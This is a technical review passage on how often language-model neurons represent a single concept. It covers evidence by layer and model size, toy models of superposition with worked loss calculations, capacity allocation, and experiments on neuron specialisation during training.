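The early layers have many single-concept neurons if a concept can be just a word, such as "school", but few if it must be more than that. Many of the other neurons there respond to thousands of unrelated phrases. A third group fires on a very large share of tokens, so these neurons can't stand for anything rare. Gurnee and colleagues found that they are mostly in the first quarter of a model, seldom recur across seeds, and tend to write nearly the opposite of what they detect. An average over an early layer mixes all three groups, so it describes none of them well.

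The evidence that single-concept neurons are most common in the middle layers comes from selected examples. Researchers used probes to find the best neuron for each language or document type they chose, and most of these neurons were in the middle layers. Nobody has counted the single-concept neurons in each layer, so the middle layers might have the clearest ones without having the most.

If a neuron can qualify by its effect on the output, the late layers have by far the largest share of single-concept neurons. Going by the densities Lad and colleagues reported, prediction and suppression neurons each make up 2–5% of a layer in GPT-2, compared with 0.45% for token detectors in the first half of OPT-66B.

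The two counts are best kept separate because they measure different things. A neuron that suppresses years responds to a guess about the next token, which is only indirectly a property of the text so far. A neuron that responds to a single concept can also affect the output in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues describe Pythia neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons make most capitalised words more likely, but they seem to have a second use, because the lower-case words they promote most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which follow a full stop in web addresses.

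Other neurons have a clear function unrelated to vocabulary. When one neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium fires, an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) in the next layer attends more to the marker at the start of the text. The head gets almost no information from that marker, so the neuron effectively reduces the head's output. None of the tests in the first table would detect this neuron.

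Layers specialise in similar ways across training runs. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for each neuron's closest match in models trained from other random seeds, the match was usually at a similar depth.

### Model size

Four kinds of evidence bear on size, and they point in different directions:

| Evidence | Larger models have | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 1 to 64 layers | About the same share | Only 60 neurons per model |
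| Explanation scores in the GPT-2 family | Much lower scores | The explainer stayed the same while the concepts may have got harder |
| Recurrence across seeds, GPT-2 small and medium | A smaller share | GPT-2 small may be an outlier |
| One-neuron probes in Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Better single neurons on average, with many exceptions | More neurons to search, and broad neurons that split into narrow ones |

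The evidence from recurrence is weaker than it looks. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but its correlations have almost the same distribution as those of the larger GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with very similar weights. If several near-copies of a neuron all recur, they raise the share of neurons that recur without adding concepts, so GPT-2 small might have unusually many duplicates rather than unusually many clean neurons.

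The fall in explanation scores could mean that a smaller share of neurons in larger models stand for a single concept, or that their neurons stand for subtler concepts. Suppose 1,000 of a small model's 10,000 neurons each stand for one easy concept. In a larger model, 4,000 of 40,000 neurons each stand for one concept, but half of those concepts are too subtle for the explainer to identify. The measured share will be 10% in the first model and 5% in the second, although the true share is 10% in both.

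One way to separate the two explanations is to look only at concepts too simple for subtlety to matter, such as single tokens. Voita and colleagues found that larger OPT models have more neurons that detect single tokens, and the gap between small and large models was wider for sequences of two and three tokens. So there is no sign that larger models lose dedicated neurons for simple concepts, but these are counts, and a count can rise while the share of neurons falls. Another test is to use a better explainer, which should raise scores more in large models than in small ones if the large models' concepts are merely subtler.

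Comparisons between model families can't show how size alone affects the estimates, because other things differ too. The studies of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B differ in both architecture and explainer, OPT and GPT-2 differ in activation function, and a wider search gave higher estimates for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. The human ratings, which changed little with model size, are the cleanest comparison because the same raters judged every size blind, but they used the loosest test.

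### Which features should get a dimension of their own

The idea that common and important features get their own neurons comes mainly from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. These are tiny networks that squeeze n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then try to recover the features. Each feature is absent most of the time, and when it is present its strength is anywhere from 0 to 1. The network computes

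x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where column Wᵢ of W is the direction in which it stores feature i. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of failing to store features, and the second is the cost of interference between them. With two features and one dimension, leaving out the second feature costs I₂. Storing both, in opposite directions, costs I₁ + I₂. A purely linear network therefore never gains by making features share.

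The ReLU changes the result because it turns negative values into zero. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, with each present with probability p, independently of the other. The network can do one of three things with its single number h.

It can set h = x₁ and leave out the second feature. The best it can do for that feature is always to guess the average, p/2, so the loss is I times the feature's variance:

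I(p/3 − p²/4)

It can set h = x₂, which costs p/3 − p²/4 in the same way.

Or it can set h = x₁ − x₂ and let the features share. The two outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If the features are present at 0.9 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the loss is

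(1 + I)p²/6

Here are the losses when the second feature is half as important as the first:

| Each feature is present | Loss if the second is left out | Loss if they share | Better choice | Sharing wins when I is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.042 | 0.250 | leave it out | never |
| 50% of the time | 0.052 | 0.063 | leave it out | 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 10% of the time | 0.015 | 0.0025 | share | 0.06 and 17.5 |
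| 1% of the time | 0.0017 | 0.000025 | share | 0.005 and 198 |

(The network could improve the shared arrangement slightly with small positive offsets, so the limits are approximate.)

When two features compete for one dimension, the loss from leaving one out is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is present. The loss from sharing the dimension is proportional to p², because sharing causes errors only when both features are present, so it falls faster as features become rarer. If each feature is present 1% of the time, one has to be about 198 times as important as the other to keep the dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues trained ten small networks for each combination of rarity and importance and found the same three outcomes, in which one feature, the other or both used the dimension, with abrupt changes between them.

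With more features, the less important ones start to share dimensions first. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, the five most important each had their own dimension when all features were always present. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to pair up. When features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions, including the most important. Under this theory, an important feature can still lose its own dimension, but it will be among the last to do so.

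### A common feature next to a rare one

In these experiments, all features were usually equally rare, whereas text contains common and rare features side by side. The calculation extends easily. If the first feature is present with probability p₁ and the second with a much smaller probability p₂, sharing costs p₁p₂(1 + I)/6, and leaving out the second feature costs about Ip₂/3. The rare feature's probability cancels, and sharing wins when

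I > p₁ / (2 − p₁)

How important a rare feature must be to share with a common one depends on how often the common feature is present to interfere, not on how rare the other is. If the common feature is present on 1% of tokens, it will share with any rare feature that is at least 0.5% as important per occurrence. If it is present on 20% of tokens, the rare feature must be at least 11% as important, and at 50% it must be at least a third as important. Common features have some protection from sharing, but a feature present on 1% of tokens, as French might be, has very little. If the two features can never occur together, sharing causes no interference.

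*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy models with 1,000 features of unequal frequency tended to represent the more frequent ones better. The length of a feature's direction was usually close to 0 or 1, so most features were either represented or left out. But a direction can have a length of 1 and still overlap with others, so this doesn't show that the frequent features each had their own dimension.

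### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the same idea into a general rule. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features stored in opposite directions have ½ each, and three at 120° to one another in two dimensions have ⅔ each. The capacities of the network's features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

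Training should allocate this limited capacity wherever a little more of it reduces the loss most. A feature gets a whole dimension if, when it already has almost all of one, adding capacity would still reduce the loss by more than a threshold rate that is the same for every feature. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than that rate. Features share dimensions only if the benefit of adding capacity falls to the threshold somewhere in between.

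Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that must compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. (It is closer to an MLP than a network that only stores features and recovers them.) If k is the kurtosis of the features and λ is the going rate, feature i shares when

2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

and no feature shares if k is 3 or less. Rare features have high kurtosis. For a feature that takes values evenly spread around zero when it is present, k is 9/(5p), so sharing starts only when features are present less than 60% of the time. That is close to the 57% at which two equally important features start to share in the earlier calculation. At p = 10%, features with an importance between 0.12λ and λ share. At 1%, the range runs from 0.011λ to λ.

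The two toy models differ in how much more important than the rest a feature must be to avoid sharing a dimension, which is the point that matters most for counting. With six features in three dimensions, the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues give a feature its own dimension whenever it is 2.5 times as important as the rest, however rare they all are. When they ran the other toy model with the same numbers, features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. Nobody knows which of the two a language model resembles more.

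The capacity formula also doesn't determine whether a feature with its own dimension has its own neuron, because rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged. Something else has to align the dimensions with the neurons. Nor does the formula determine how many meanings a shared neuron has. The storage model tends to form small groups of features that interfere only with one another, so a neuron could have as few as two meanings. The model that computes squares puts all its shared features into one large group, so each neuron responds to many of them. The early neurons in Pythia that fire on a huge variety of phrases look more like the second case.

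### Neurons that specialise during training

Neurons could also come to stand for a single concept for reasons other than budgets. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data. Each input came from one of 25 equally common clusters, and the right answer depended on a different direction in each cluster. The networks weren't given the cluster labels, so they had to learn to identify each input's cluster as well as apply the right rule.

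They called a neuron specialised if its weights lay almost entirely in the plane formed by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy (its average squared activation, summed over clusters) came from that cluster. They considered only active neurons, the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. ReGLU in this table is a gated design like SwiGLU, but with a ReLU gate. The last two columns come from multiplying out the others:

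| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised | Monosemantic, of the specialised | Monosemantic, of the active | Monosemantic, of all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% | 4% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% | 4% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% | 3% |

ReLU has the lowest share if the denominator is active neurons and the highest if it is all neurons. Every row used the same data and test, so the activation function alone could make a comparison between, say, OPT and Llama misleading.

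The threshold of one half is low. A neuron that fired at a typical strength of 10 on one cluster and 9 on another would pass, because 10²/(10² + 9²) is 55%. But many neurons far exceeded the threshold. In a second experiment with 50 clusters, the specialised ReLU neurons got an average of 97% of their energy from their own cluster.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons must specialise in a simplified version of the problem. If the weights start very small, the network's output is close to zero, so each neuron at first learns independently of the others. It turns towards the direction that correlates best with the right answers. Directions that mix several clusters are unstable, so a slight lean towards one cluster grows until the neuron is aligned with it. The random starting weights determine which cluster that is, and all are equally likely. With m neurons and K clusters,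 the chance that every cluster gets at least one neuron is more than 1 − Ke^(−m/K). For 25 clusters, this formula guarantees a chance of at least 99% with 200 neurons, but gives no guarantee with 50.

The theorem covers only the direction of a neuron's weights early in training, not whether the neuron fires for only one cluster. It also applies to networks with far more neurons than clusters, whereas language models probably have more features than neurons. Because the clusters are equally common, neither the theorem nor the experiments cover the effect of rarity. Presumably, more neurons would align with a more common cluster.

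The experiments show that spare neurons aren't enough to make most neurons clean. This network had 164 neurons for each cluster, but 84% of its active ReLU neurons still didn't specialise. This is another reason to doubt that the early layers of OPT have clean detectors simply because they have spare neurons.

### How well the theory fits the cases

| Concept | What the theory suggests | What researchers found |
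|---|---|---|
| French text, Go code | Late to share, since they are common and useful | Neurons that are nearly clean, with rare second meanings not ruled out |
| "Social security" and other phrases | Share, since they are rare and never coincide | Each shared among neurons with many meanings |
| "School", "he" and other single words | Common ones are useful, but sharing is cheap because they never coincide | Dedicated neurons for some, often several per word in GPT-2 |
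| Verbs, passive verbs | Late to share, since they are very common | Neurons that match the grammatical category only roughly |
| Rare facts and names | Share or go missing | Very little evidence |

The results for contexts and phrases fit the theory well, but they are weak tests of it because nobody measured the importance of French or "social security" before looking for its neuron. The strict version of the theory also predicts that even a French neuron also represents some rare feature, and the evidence couldn't have ruled that out.

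The theory only partly explains the results for single words. Many of the words with their own neurons are common, as the theory predicts. But the reasons for expecting phrases to share neurons also apply to words. Two words can't occupy the same position, and a word is either present or absent, which makes words easier to pack together than features of varying strength. Yet some words have a neuron of their own, or even several. Words and phrases may differ just because there are 50,000 tokens and billions of possible pairs.

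There is hardly any evidence about rare concepts. Balanced probing data, random samples of text and the scan for three-token sequences in OPT are all poor tests of them. None of these studies sorted concepts by frequency and measured how the share with a clean neuron changes. OPT would be an easy place to start, since its detectors cover about a fifth of the vocabulary. If the theory is right, the tokens they cover should be more common, or more useful for prediction, than the rest.
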